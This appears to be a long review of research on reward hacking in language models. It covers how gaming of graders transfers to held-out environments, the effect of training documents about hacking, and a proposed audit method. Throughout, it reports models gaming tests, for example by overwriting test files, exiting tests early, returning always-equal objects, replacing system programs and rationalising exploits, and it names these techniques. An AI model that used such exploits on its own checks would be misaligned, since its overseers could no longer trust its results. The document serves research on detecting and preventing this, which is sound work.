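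Later reinforcement learning doesn't reliably remove a model's learned responses to cues. Murray and colleagues compared versions of Tülu 3 after supervised fine-tuning, after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and after reinforcement learning with automatic graders. The cued behaviours sometimes strengthened and sometimes weakened, but generally didn't disappear. Dubiński and colleagues cite a related result from MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose safety training removed misalignment in chat-like tests but left up to 70% of it in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

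The makeup of the training data probably matters too. In the insecure-code experiments, training on harmless conversations as well encouraged the model to distinguish between contexts. Many transfer studies train only on hackable tasks in one template, so the model never sees a contrasting context in which it must behave well. Their models may therefore hack in a wider range of contexts than a commercial model trained on a few hackable tasks among many honest ones. A study could overestimate how widely a commercial model would hack and still underestimate how often it would hack on prompts that resemble the hackable ones.

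### Multiple-choice questions in the 2024 study

All eight datasets in the 2024 study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, four for training and four for testing, contained multiple-choice questions. This shared format makes it hard to separate the effect of a general tendency to hack from the effect of the format after the fact.

The researchers first taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason in a hidden scratchpad, which the grader ignored. They then ran 15 rounds of expert iteration, each time fine-tuning the model on the best of its five answers to each of 100 questions from each training dataset. Hacking on the test datasets rose 2.6-fold on average, but the gains ranged from 1 percentage point for the email assistant to 19 for code selection.

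The scratchpads suggest that the model had learned something broader than particular answers. In a sample labelled by GPT-4 Turbo, the model reasoned more often after training about what the user believed and how its answer would be evaluated. Such reasoning could help with many graders. But the training and test questions shared a system prompt and a multiple-choice format, so the model may have learned to reason this way only when it saw that prompt and format. Testing it on free-form questions without the scratchpad prompt would have helped to show how widely the reasoning generalized.

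In separate experiments, control models trained on harmless answers also hacked more in most settings. The hack-trained models hacked even more, and format practice alone can't explain the difference because both groups had practised the same format.

The comparison doesn't rule out the multiple-choice format as a cue, though. The hack-trained models learned to hack in multiple-choice questions, while the control models learned to be honest in them. If the format prompted each group to do what it had practised, the hack-trained models would still hack more on the test datasets. The training data partly protected against this because the honest answer earned the most reward in about half of the questions, so the format alone wasn't a cue to choose a dishonest answer. It could still have prompted the model to look for whatever answer the grader preferred.

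The harmless-data comparison also doesn't apply to the 2.6-fold rise, which compares one model before and after expert iteration. To measure how much of that rise came from practice with the questions, the researchers would have needed a second model trained for the same 15 rounds with a grader that rewarded honest answers.

Another set of experiments is evidence that the format doesn't fully explain the transfer. The researchers used few-shot learning instead of fine-tuning, putting 20 example answers in the prompt and then asking a question from a different dataset. With scratchpads, hacking transferred strongly between the four training datasets, which resembled one another in content as well as format. Transfer to the four test datasets was poor. If the multiple-choice format had been a sufficient cue, the examples should have raised hacking on those datasets too.

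Fine-tuning transferred more widely, although it failed to raise hacking on code selection when the model used a scratchpad. The researchers think few-shot learning may work less well when datasets differ greatly. That is plausible, but then the few-shot results can't establish what the fine-tuned models had learned. The study is also weak evidence of how often a commercial model would learn to hack rewards, because between 50% and 100% of the training questions were hackable and the hacks were simple enough that a model could sometimes choose one by accident.

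## Exploits the model already knows from pretraining

Even if a held-out environment has a new grader, a new prompt template and an exploit that no training environment rewarded, the model's pretraining data may have included that exploit in code, documentation or research papers. If the model cheats more in the held-out environment after training, the training may only have made it more likely to use an exploit it had already learned.

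### Knowing, recognising and being willing

To use an exploit deliberately, a model has to know the technique, recognise that it would work in this environment, and be willing to use it. (Willingness here just means how often the model uses an exploit it has recognised.) Let $k$ be the share of held-out environments with an exploit the model knows, $r$ the chance that it recognises the exploit there, and $w$ the chance that it then uses it. The hacking rate is roughly

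$$h = k \times r \times w$$

Training can raise any of the three. In the invented numbers below, each row produces the same rise, from 4.5% to 36%.

| What training raised | $k \times r \times w$ before | $k \times r \times w$ after |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 |
| Recognition | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 |
| Willingness | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 |

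The model learned new exploits only in the first row. In the second, it got better at spotting where an exploit it already knew applies, which is closer to what the discovery claim requires. In the third, it became more willing to cheat, which supports part of the general claim but gives no reason to think it would find an unfamiliar weakness.

Beigi and colleagues have the best evidence that a model can understand exploits without regularly using them. They questioned their model about a fixed set of hacks during training. Its scores passed a set threshold at about step 27 for judging correctness, at step 47 for predicting the tests and at step 103 for explaining the exploit, all well before it began to hack regularly. In the copy that they later retrained on the complete tests, hacking nearly disappeared, but the share of hacks that the model could fully explain stayed above 0.7.

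The formula is too simple in one respect, because a model can also use an exploit without recognising it as one. In one example from the same study, the model at step 40 returned an object that compares as equal to everything and reasoned that this was a correct solution. By step 140, it wrote that the object did not solve the problem but would pass the tests.

### Why a held-out exploit may not be new

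The exploits in that environment use ordinary features of Python. Programmers use `conftest.py` to share set-up code between pytest tests, `sys.exit` to end a program, and the `__eq__` method to define when two objects count as equal. If a model was trained on a lot of public Python code, its training data included many harmless uses of all three. To turn one into an exploit, the model only has to work out that the grader relies on that feature.

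Some public text also describes the exploits outright, so a model may have learned about `conftest.py` hacks in pretraining even if a researcher keeps them out of the training environments. To rule this out, the researcher would have to control the pretraining data, or at least search it, and few developers publish theirs. Olmo 3's pretraining data is public, and someone could search it for descriptions of exploits much as Spiesberger and colleagues searched it for benchmark problems.

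The alternative is to add the knowledge deliberately and see what changes.

### Seventy thousand documents about three exploits

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute did this in March 2026, in their reproduction of MacDiarmid and colleagues' study. They generated about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and blog posts, describing the same three pytest exploits. They trained four open-weight models on the documents for two passes, a total of about 150 million tokens, with no ordinary text mixed in. After brief instruction tuning, they ran reinforcement learning on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, in an environment where all three exploits worked but the prompt didn't mention them.

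Training on the documents implanted knowledge of the exploits. The trained models mentioned one of the three exploits in 25% to 30% of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models.

That knowledge alone led to very little hacking. Before reinforcement learning, and without hints in the prompt, the models hacked at a low rate, while the original models never did. Mild encouragement in the prompt raised the rate.

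Both Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, then learned to hack in both of their reinforcement learning runs. GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b didn't learn to hack in any of theirs.

With the documents alone, GPT-OSS seems to have lacked the habit of recalling the exploit while writing code, which left reinforcement learning with little to amplify. Unwillingness could also explain the result, since OpenAI had already trained those models to behave well, but another of the group's experiments makes this less likely. In that experiment, the system prompt described the exploits and explicitly told the model not to use them, yet all four models, including GPT-OSS, learned to hack under most training settings.

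The comparison between families is confounded, though, because the Olmo models came from checkpoints before any post-training, whereas the GPT-OSS models had been through all of OpenAI's post-training. The difference in results might come from that or from something else about the models.

GPT-OSS-120b found exploits unaided in Yudelson and Ivanov's more varied environments, where the researchers also ordered the tasks to encourage exploration. More exploits give a model more chances to find one by accident, which may be why the same model learned there but failed on CodeContests. If so, the result of a transfer study can depend as much on how easily the model can find a first exploit in the training environment as on its pretraining data.

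Once a model has learned to hack, it may not need to recognise anything to do so. A reader deleted the written reasoning of one of the released Olmo or GPT-OSS checkpoints and let the model continue from there. It still hacked in all 20 samples, though it failed badly at solving the problems. This was an informal check of one checkpoint, but it suggests that hacking had become a reflex, which a held-out pytest environment would trigger as readily as a training one.

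The documents also raised the average misalignment score of Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120b before any reinforcement learning, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect in their own model. A researcher studying emergent misalignment who compared the final model with the original would attribute the part of the total rise that came from the documents to reward hacking. Golechha and colleagues avoided this with control models that went through the same training with the exploits disabled.

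### Documents that discuss hacking without showing it

The UK documents described techniques. Text can also affect willingness, by describing how models like this one behave.

In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (a different study from the multi-agent one by Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues). They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents. In one set, Claude always hacks when it gets the chance, and Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit. In the other, Claude never hacks and the environments are secure. Neither set contains a demonstration of a hack, and both use the vocabulary of reward hacking about equally often, so any difference in their effects should come from what they claim.

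The researchers trained several pretrained models on each set and tested them on office-style tasks with an incentive to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with known faults. The table shows how often a judge model found a hack.

| Model | No documents | "Claude always hacks" | "Claude never hacks" |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL (largest internal model) | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

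Two smaller models, L and S, didn't fit the pattern. The documents about a hacking Claude didn't increase hacking in L, and the researchers couldn't identify why. The documents about an honest Claude didn't reduce hacking in S, which had trouble staying on task at all. The measure is also imprecise, because some of its criteria, such as using pretentious language, would flag an honest but clumsy answer.

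A more serious hack, overwriting the test function in a Python exercise, stayed very rare. After a short stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct formatting, Haiku attempted it in 0.09% of cases if it had been trained on text saying that Claude always hacks, compared with 0.02% if it had been trained on neither set of texts. Realistic post-training reduced this rate to zero or nearly zero. Milder effects on hacking and sycophancy sometimes remained, but were much weaker.

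Hu and colleagues present the work as preliminary and stress that they used an unusually large amount of text on one subject at the end of pretraining. Such claims would be much sparser in ordinary pretraining data. Still, the study shows that training text can raise or lower a model's hacking rate without teaching it any exploits.

### How often would the model try it anyway?

Whether reinforcement learning picks up an exploit depends more on how often the model produces it than on whether the model can. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) measured this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* for language-model judges that compare a model's answer to a maths problem with the correct one. These judges accept some absurd answers, including a lone "{".

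The researchers define the exposure of an exploit as the number of rewarded uses to expect in one training step,

$$E = N \times \hat{p} \times F$$

where $N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat{p}$ is how often the starting model gives the absurd answer, and $F$ is how often the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, an exploit that makes up 4% of answers and fools the judge half the time has an exposure of about 5. At 0.3% of answers, it is about 0.4.

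Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model trained in the study, could write a "{" but almost never gave one as an answer. Of the 174,760 answers it gave before training, only 19 belonged to the 14 families of absurd answers under study. Even if a judge had accepted all 19, the exposure would have been below 0.03, about 70 times lower than for any exploit the model first learned in the main experiment. One unaltered copy, trained against a judge known to be easy to fool, gave 5 such answers in 76,800 samples and never learned to exploit them.

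Lyu and colleagues had to plant the absurd answers in a short fine-tuning stage to get any hacking, at 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples for each family. Khalifa and colleagues did much the same by accident, since 1.2% of their Countdown-Code data consisted of unnoticed hacks. Exploitation then occurred in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' main runs. The exploit that took hold first had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6. In a stricter test, they planted only two families, chosen so that the first exploit predicted by exposure differed from the one predicted by either the acceptance rate or the model's own habits. The exploit predicted by exposure took hold first in all six runs.

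This somewhat supports the idea that GPT-OSS failed to hack CodeContests because it so rarely tried. However, the evidence comes from one small model, 300 training steps and strings that fool a judge. A coding exploit has to fit into a working program, and a larger model may find it by reasoning. Exposure also predicts only which exploit emerges first. In several runs, an exploit with a higher acceptance rate later overtook the first one, and some of these later exploits had started with too little exposure to look dangerous.

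High exposure wasn't always enough either, since exploitation occurred only on hard problems. On easy ones, even exploits with an exposure as high as 9.4 led to no exploitation, because correct answers earned most of the reward and an accepted hack stood out less.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

Although an exploit's starting rate matters a lot, *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that the overall hacking rate before training poorly predicts when hacking becomes common. The study recorded 325 reinforcement-learning runs on LeetCode problems with Qwen3 models and noted the first step at which at least half of the attempts were hacks. A model with a higher initial rate sometimes took longer to reach that step. Even with the same starting model, the timing changed with the order of the problems, the number of attempts per problem and the learning rate.

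This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared specific exploits within one training recipe. The initial rate in the LeetCode runs may also include behaviour that isn't cheating. In one of the two environments, the model can write the `run_tests()` function that, according to the prompt, will check its solution. The detector flags any such function that is strictly weaker than the real tests, so it could count a model as hacking for innocently adding three example tests when the real suite has dozens.

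The researchers' simulator tracks the chances of a correct answer, a hack and anything else for each problem. It learns from real runs how a reward on one problem changes those chances on others. After fitting it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, they predicted when hacking would typically take over in a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new recipes, with an error of 11.3%. Estimating this from five actual runs of each recipe gave an error of 23.5%, because runs vary so much.

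For a transfer study, the variation may matter more than the forecast. If two models train for the same number of steps, but hacking takes over at step 50 in one and step 150 in the other, the first gets far more practice at hacking. That extra practice alone could explain a difference in their held-out hacking. The simulator can't show whether it does, because it needs example runs on the same set of problems and doesn't predict behaviour in other environments.

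### Choosing older models

A model can also learn exploits during its developer's own reinforcement learning, which outsiders can't inspect. The copy that Beigi and colleagues retrained on complete tests appeared to hack very little, but it soon relearned hacking when the flawed reward returned. A released model might have a similar history. Its baseline hacking rate would be low, and a researcher would conclude that the new training environments had taught it to hack when they had only brought back earlier behavior.

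Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, try to avoid this problem by using Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, which they date to late 2024. They regard these models as the last generation before reinforcement learning with automatic graders became standard in post-training. They argue that any hacking should then come from their own experiment.

Their results show that this guarantees little. Both models began rewriting the test function in the first steps of training, though nothing in the prompt suggested it. The rewritten tests mostly failed at first because they contained real checks that the model's own solution couldn't pass. The models then went back to solving problems honestly for about 15 steps, earned little reward, and returned to rewriting the tests, this time with print statements that never fail.

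Wu and Tang describe the early rewrites as failed hacks. A simpler explanation is that the models wrote tests because they had learned from ordinary code that solutions often come with them. Reinforcement learning would then have turned a harmless habit from pretraining into an exploit. On either reading, the models showed the behaviour before they were rewarded for it, so the researchers did not exclude it by leaving out earlier reinforcement learning.

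The same environment also led two newer models to hack, both of which had already been through reinforcement learning. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B ended up hacking in 79.0% and 75.2% of test attempts, against 99.9% for Phi and 78.9% for Llama. These rates give no sign that earlier reinforcement learning makes a model hack more, but the models differ in too many other ways, including ability, to conclude that it has no effect. When Wu and Tang gave Phi easier problems, it kept solving them without returning to hacking, while the weaker Llama went back to hacking.

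Older models are also small and weak by current standards, so a study that relies on them provides less evidence about the models developers now train.

### Published hacks as future training data

Research on reward hacking produces a lot of text about how to do it. Hu and colleagues at Anthropic released both of their document sets in full, and transcripts from the trained models. The UK group released its 70,000 documents, its environments and many of its models' attempts. Deng and colleagues plan to publish a dataset from their runs of more than 19.3 million attempts.

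Later models may have trained on this material, or may yet do so, but this is conjecture. Golechha and colleagues think that documents about reward hacking could easily enter pretraining data and may already have done so. Filters caught few reworded benchmark problems in Spiesberger and colleagues' study, so they might not help much here, but nobody seems to have run the same test on exploits.

The effect is just as uncertain. In the experiments described above, researchers trained on concentrated documents, but a few thousand pages in a corpus of trillions of words might have no measurable effect. Transcripts of successful hacks could matter more than discussion because they show the behaviour, or post-training could remove the effect of both. Papers that condemn reward hacking might reduce it, as the documents about an honest Claude did.

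Public text now contains many examples of coding agents that cheat on tests but otherwise behave well. One reader of Yudelson and Ivanov's study conjectured that a model learning to reward hack in training might adopt this familiar character instead of a malicious one, which would explain why the study's models became hackers without becoming misaligned. The reader thought this unlikely for GPT-OSS and possible for Kimi, but no experiment has tested it.

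Even if the size of the effect is unknown, an exploit that appeared in a public dataset in 2025 is a doubtful choice for a held-out exploit when the model's pretraining data runs into 2026.

### If both copies read the same text

An obvious objection is that pretraining can't explain why a model cheats more after training. Transfer studies compare the trained model with the same model before training, and both were pretrained on the same documents.

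Pretraining alone can't produce the difference, so training must contribute to it. But the objection assumes that the two causes add, whereas in the formula at the start of this section they multiply. Suppose training raises willingness from 0.1 to 0.8 and changes nothing else, and that the model has a 0.5 chance of recognising an exploit it knows. If it knows an exploit in 90% of the held-out environments, its hacking rate rises by 31.5 percentage points. If it knows one in only 10%, the same training raises the rate by 3.5 points. A study of the first set would report strong transfer and a study of the second almost none.

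The Anthropic note contains a real case of this kind. Hu and colleagues took models trained on different documents and trained them all to be helpful, after which the models all reasoned about reward at similarly low rates. The researchers then gave them the same reinforcement learning, with a grader that accepted hacks. Hacking rose in every model, but the models trained on documents saying that Claude always hacks reasoned about maximising reward substantially more often than the others. A researcher who compared only one of these models before and after reinforcement learning would have attributed the whole change to that training.

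The untrained copy may also be more capable of hacking than its baseline score indicates. *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024) reports that GPT-4o, o1-preview and their smaller versions could game their instructions without any training on hackable tasks, just by reflecting on earlier attempts within one conversation. A baseline limited to a single attempt would miss this ability, as would one measured without asking the model to hack. EleutherAI found that fine-tuning mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

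Suppose a model cheats unprompted in 4% of held-out environments before training and in 30% after, but before training it already succeeded in 35% when asked to cheat. Training caused the 26-point rise, which is good evidence that the model has become more willing to cheat, and that may be what a developer most needs to know. But the rise doesn't show that the model discovered any new hacks, because it could already have produced that many before training. For evidence of discovery, the researcher would have to check whether the trained model succeeds in environments where the untrained one failed even when asked.

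## Auditing a study for overlap

An outside researcher could run seven checks on a published transfer study, one of which is to ask the untrained model to hack the held-out environments. Researchers have done most of these checks in some form, usually to find flaws in a single benchmark. Applying them to both the training and held-out environments of a transfer study is mostly a proposal.

| Step | What the auditor needs | Has anyone published it? |
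|---|---|---|
| 1. List the components of every environment | Environment code | Yes, for single benchmarks |
| 2. Compare grading code and harness versions | Environment code | Version records exist, but the comparison is a proposal |
| 3. Label the exploit in each successful hack | Transcripts | Yes |
| 4. Run the training exploits in the held-out environments (the replay test) | Code and transcripts | Only close relatives |
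| 5. Swap prompt templates between the two sets | Both models | For other behaviours, not for hacking |
| 6. Ask the untrained model to describe or find the held-out exploits | The untrained model | Partly |
| 7. Search the training data for the exploits | Open training data | For test questions, not for exploits |

### Components and versions

Wang and colleagues automated the first step for individual benchmarks and wrote a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for manual audits. Their tool first finds the program that launches the evaluation, the scoring functions, the task configuration files and the environment the agent works in. It then maps the places where the evaluator handles something the agent can change. For a transfer study, an auditor would record the same information for every training and held-out environment, add the prompt template and the source of the tasks, and compare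 the records.

The second step is easier if the researchers kept good records. *StoreBench* (2026), a commerce environment for training and testing agents, stores the exact version of the source code with every attempt, along with an identifier for the container image and hashes of the data and calibration files. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the file changes. Two graders with the same hash are identical, but graders with different hashes may still work the same way, since adding one comment changes the hash. The auditor therefore has to read both graders and note how each decides that an attempt has passed, because two test files with no lines in common can both rely on the exit status.

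*Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) reports a narrower overlap check. The study trains a model to gain administrator rights on Linux machines. Its training and held-out scenarios draw values such as passwords and file paths from separate pools, and a later audit confirmed that the pools shared no values. This rules out success through a memorised password, but not through a technique that works with any password, because both sets of scenarios use the same families of generators.

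### Different prompts from the same source

Research on detecting reward hacking shows that a check for identical prompts can be misleading. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined eleven public datasets of hacks and honest answers, including Countdown-Code. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on six of these datasets to distinguish hacks from honest answers, and split the data in two ways.

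In the stricter split, Quan and colleagues trained on five sources and tested on the sixth, repeating this for each source. The average AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, although on School of Reward Hacks it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. In the other split, they only compared hashes to make sure that no identical prompt appeared in both training and test data, and the AUC rose from 0.783 to 0.997. They point out that this split doesn't measure transfer to unseen sources, because all six sources also appear in training.

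The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first is an average over sources and the second comes from one pooled test set of 514 examples. But the second gain is about six times as large as the first, which suggests that the detector learned to recognise features of each source. According to Quan and colleagues, these could include recurring templates, formatting and how the source's creators assigned labels. They add that even the stricter split doesn't exclude paraphrased prompts or contamination from pretraining. A transfer study that splits one collection of environments at random has the same problem, even if every prompt is different.

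### Labelling the exploits

For the third step, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) offer a ready-made set of labels in *Terminal Wrench*. They told three frontier models to look for ways to pass tasks from five public benchmarks without solving them, and collected 3,632 successful hacks in 331 environments. Each hack has one or more of eleven labels.

| Label | Hacks | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
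| Hollow implementation | 2,243 | Passes the tests with no real logic |
| Output spoofing | 1,071 | Makes up the expected output |
| Constraint loophole | 849 | Follows the wording of the task but not its intent |
| Structural extraction | 529 | Reads the grader's code or the answers |
| Binary hijacking | 428 | Replaces or alters system programs or standard libraries |
| Algorithmic simplification | 339 | Uses a trivial method that happens to pass |
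| Mutable input tampering | 322 | Changes shared data through a side channel |
| Keyword gaming | 312 | Adds unused code to satisfy a check of the program's text |
| Metric spoofing | 236 | Manipulates timers, counters or scores |
| Security downgrading | 80 | Weakens security while reporting compliance |
| Deceptive rationalization | 38 | Presents the exploit as legitimate |

The labels are too coarse to show on their own whether two exploits are the same. "Hollow implementation" covers 62% of the hacks, so a training exploit and a held-out exploit could easily both have that label but use different techniques. "Deceptive rationalization" describes how the model presents a hack rather than how the hack works. "Binary hijacking" is more useful because it identifies both a technique and the weakness behind it, which is that the agent can change programs the grader relies on. An auditor could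 start with these eleven labels and add a second one for the weakness each hack exploits.

Bercovich and colleagues stress that the exploits in their dataset are specific to individual tasks and don't attack a shared harness. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, which has several of the same authors and counts 323 environments in the dataset, stresses that similar exploits recur across tasks. Both can be right. In one task, an agent replaced `xrandr`, a program that reports screen resolutions, with a script that printed the three the tests expected. The script is useless for any other task, but a model can use the technique of replacing a system program wherever it has permission to.

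Judge models usually assign the labels, and their mistakes can distort an audit. In Quan and colleagues' study, the four strongest detectors with complete results were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tool-use transcripts than on the other sources. This was mainly because they missed more hacks. Judges also do worse without the model's written reasoning. When Bercovich and colleagues removed it, the share of hacks that GPT-5.4 caught fell from 82% to 44%, at a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts. An auditor should check a sample of labels by hand in every environment, because a judge that is reliable in one may not be in another.

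### Listing exploits the model didn't use

Labelling covers only the exploits that appear in the transcripts. To find others, an auditor can have a model attack the environment. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* describes a careful way to do this, using 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The attacker reads the bug report, the tests that a repair must pass and the first 30 lines of the official repair, then writes up to three patches meant to pass the tests without fixing the bug. If a patch passes, the audit compares it with the official repair, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs. A task counts as hackable if a passing patch behaves differently from the official repair on any input.

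Running the patches matters because some apparent exploits are real repairs. When the attacker couldn't see the official repair, 28 of its 91 passing patches still matched it. The attacker may have memorized those repairs in pretraining, or fixing the bug may have been the shortest way to pass the tests. The comparison can also count a valid repair as an exploit because it behaves differently from the official one. Counting only differences on inputs that the bug report mentions gives a stricter list of exploits.

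The length of the list depends on the attacker. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits in 11 tasks (22.4%), while Claude Sonnet 5.5 found them in 28 or 29 tasks in each of three runs (57.8% on average) and in 35 tasks across all three. An auditor who relied on one run of the weaker model would have missed most of the hackable tasks. The attacker should be at least as capable as the model in the transfer study, though even then a failed attack doesn't rule out an exploit.

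Many of these exploits would be useless elsewhere in their exact form. One skips the repair only when either of two test functions calls the code, and another sets security options only for the file names that appear in the test. But both detect the test and treat it as a special case, and a model could reuse that technique on other tasks.

### Running old exploits in new environments

The replay test runs each exploit the model learned in training, unchanged, in every held-out environment. If an exploit still earns reward there, the model could have raised its held-out hacking rate just by repeating it. Using this test in transfer studies is a proposal, but three published methods are similar.

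Lyu and colleagues submitted the same 14 kinds of absurd answer to seven judge models on 471 maths problems. One judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of the problems, while the judge it was fine-tuned from accepted it on only 13%. They tested particular strings because a judge's acceptance rate for one string could differ by up to 67 percentage points from its average for similar strings. An auditor should likewise replay the exact exploit the model used, not a typical one from the same family.

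*StoreBench* replays its whole catalogue of known exploits each time its developers recalibrate the environment. The hacker-fixer study collected 133 attacks on KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU programs, using 15 publicly reported exploits as hints, then scored them against successive versions of the grader. The success rate fell from 62% with the original grader to 17% with the second version, had risen to 41% by the fifth, and was 0% with the final one. A replay result therefore holds only for the grader version the auditor tested, which may not be the one the study used.

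A replay can also fail because the exploit never ran properly. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, none of the 25 patches that had passed the tests would apply with plain `git apply`. An early script applied the parts that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway, without reporting an error. An auditor could mistake such a failure for a lack of overlap, so they should first confirm that the exploit still works in its training environment and then check that it runs completely in the held-out one.

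### An invented replay table

Suppose a model learned three exploits in training, and the study tested it in four held-out environments with 100 tasks each. The model attempted every task once before training and once after. The first three rows show the share of tasks in which each exploit, run unchanged, earns reward.

| | Sorting problems | Database queries | Website repairs | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
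| End the tests early with a success signal | 100% | 0% | 0% | Can't run |
| Overwrite the test file | 100% | 0% | 0% | Can't run |
| Copy the answers from an unprotected file | 0% | 90% | 0% | Can't run |
| **Hacking rate before training** | 4% | 6% | 5% | 9% |
| **Hacking rate after training** | 62% | 38% | 13% | 15% |

Over all four environments, hacking rose from 6% to 32%, so the study would report a transfer of 26 percentage points. But at least one training exploit works on the sorting problems and the database queries. Without those two environments, hacking rose from 7% to 14%, or 7 points. The 95% confidence interval for this smaller rise is about 1 to 13 points, and it understates the uncertainty because a different pair of environments might have given a different result.

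Removing whole environments also discards any new hacks in them. The labels from the third step let the auditor avoid this. Suppose that after training, 57 of the 62 hacks on sorting problems used a training exploit, but only 10 of the 38 on database queries did. Before training, the figures were 1 of 4 and 2 of 6. The auditor can keep all 400 tasks and count only the hacks that did not use a training exploit.

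| Calculation | Before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 6% | 32% | 26 points |
| Without sorting and databases | 7% | 14% | 7 points |
| All environments, new exploits only | 5.25% | 15.25% | 10 points |

The last figure may be too low, because a model that has already ended the tests early does not need another exploit on that task. The figure also depends on accurate labels. If the judge mistook a tenth of the 67 reused exploits for new ones, the rise would look almost 2 points larger than it was.

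The database queries show why the replay test alone isn't enough. Copying the answers would have worked on 90% of those tasks, but the model used that exploit in only 10 of its 38 hacks. A successful replay shows only that a shared exploit could have produced the rise. Lyu and colleagues also saw real exploits go unused in nine cases. Each time, an absurd answer had enough exposure, judging by the other runs, for the model to learn to exploit it, but the model learned to exploit an answer with higher exposure instead.

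An auditor who runs exploits unchanged can also miss overlap. Suppose overwriting the test file fails on the website repairs only because the tests are in a differently named folder. A capable model would find the right folder, so this environment has the same weakness as the sorting problems. If the auditor removes the website repairs too, only the essays remain, where hacking rose from 9% to 15%. With 100 attempts before training and 100 after, the confidence interval for that increase runs from about −3 to 15 points, so the study no longer has clear evidence of transfer to new exploits.

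An auditor should therefore report two replays, one with the exploit unchanged and one with obvious details such as file paths corrected. A model can make the corrections. In a similar test on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the hacker-fixer study gave Gemini 3.1 Pro descriptions of eight known exploits and asked it to carry them out. Half of the attempts passed the original graders, and 39% passed the hardened ones.

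### Swapping the templates

A replay can't detect a habit that depends on the wording of the prompt, as the misaligned answers in the Python-string experiment did. To look for one, the auditor can swap the templates, presenting the held-out tasks in the training template and the training tasks in the held-out template, while keeping the graders the same. Researchers have changed templates to study misalignment and other learned habits, but the full swap is a proposal for auditing hacking transfer.

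The untrained model also has to be evaluated with both templates, because a template can affect how often a model hacks even without training. Suppose the trained model hacks 30% of the held-out tasks with the training template and 18% with the tasks' original template, while the untrained model hacks 6% and 5%. Transfer is then 24 points with the training template and 13 with the original, so 11 points depend on the template. The two templates need to give the same information about files and tests. If only one mentions that the model can edit `test.py`, swapping templates also changes which exploits the model is likely to notice.

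### Questioning the untrained model

The sixth step is to find out what the model could do before training. The auditor can start with an open question, such as how a program might pass these tests without solving the problem, since naming the exploit would give it away. The auditor then asks the model to hack the held-out tasks, and finally gives it the same tasks without asking it to hack them. EleutherAI's experiments included the last two checks. Lyu and colleagues measured unprompted behaviour by sampling 16 answers to each of 250 problems before training. This used about 5% as many answers as one training run and was enough to identify every exploit that could take hold first.

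If the untrained model doesn't find an exploit, the result is hard to interpret. In one KernelBench task, the grader divides the running time of a reference program by that of the model's program. An attacker that could read the grader's code slowed down the reference program and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. Attackers that couldn't read the code never found this trick in 49 attempts. But an attacker with a 5% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all 49 about 8% of the time. The auditor therefore needs to run many attempts, and the untrained model should see as much of the environment as the trained model does.

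### Searching the training data

The last step requires a model with public training data, such as the Olmo models from the Allen Institute for AI. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that traces these models' answers to their training text. The tool finds the passages of an answer that appear word for word in the data, keeps the longest and most unusual ones, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, it searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of training data, and tracing an average answer takes about 4.5 seconds.

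An auditor could ask an Olmo model to write a held-out exploit and then trace the answer back to the training data. The tracing tool is poorly suited to code, though, because its matches stop at full stops and line breaks, which would split a nine-line configuration file into fragments. Renamed variables also break exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that the tool worked well on 7-token passages but ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did on passages longer than 15 tokens. The search engine behind the tool also accepts direct queries, which would work better for fixed names such as `conftest.py`. Someone would still have to read the results, because most mentions of that file are harmless.

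*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a different tool, which removes training documents that share sequences of words with benchmark questions. An auditor could give it descriptions of exploits instead, but it would probably miss most paraphrases, just as it missed the reworded benchmark problems that Spiesberger and colleagues found.

Their own method is more promising for exploits. They converted benchmark problems and training text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings, and had a judge model compare the closest matches. Converting 260 GB of text took about two days on eight H100 GPUs. The judge had to read many matches per problem, because the closest match was a true equivalent for only 28.4% of CodeForces problems. When it read the closest 100 from each dataset, it found an equivalent for 75.9%. The judge also missed some equivalents, including 30.4%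 of those in which one CodeForces problem was only part of the other.

Nobody seems to have searched for exploits in this way, and a search that found none would not prove that they were absent from the training data. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data but only 1% of its pretraining data. If 100 pretraining documents explained an exploit, a random 1% sample would have about a 37% chance of containing none of them. Finding a document isn't conclusive either. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the documents their tool retrieves as the cause of a model's answer.

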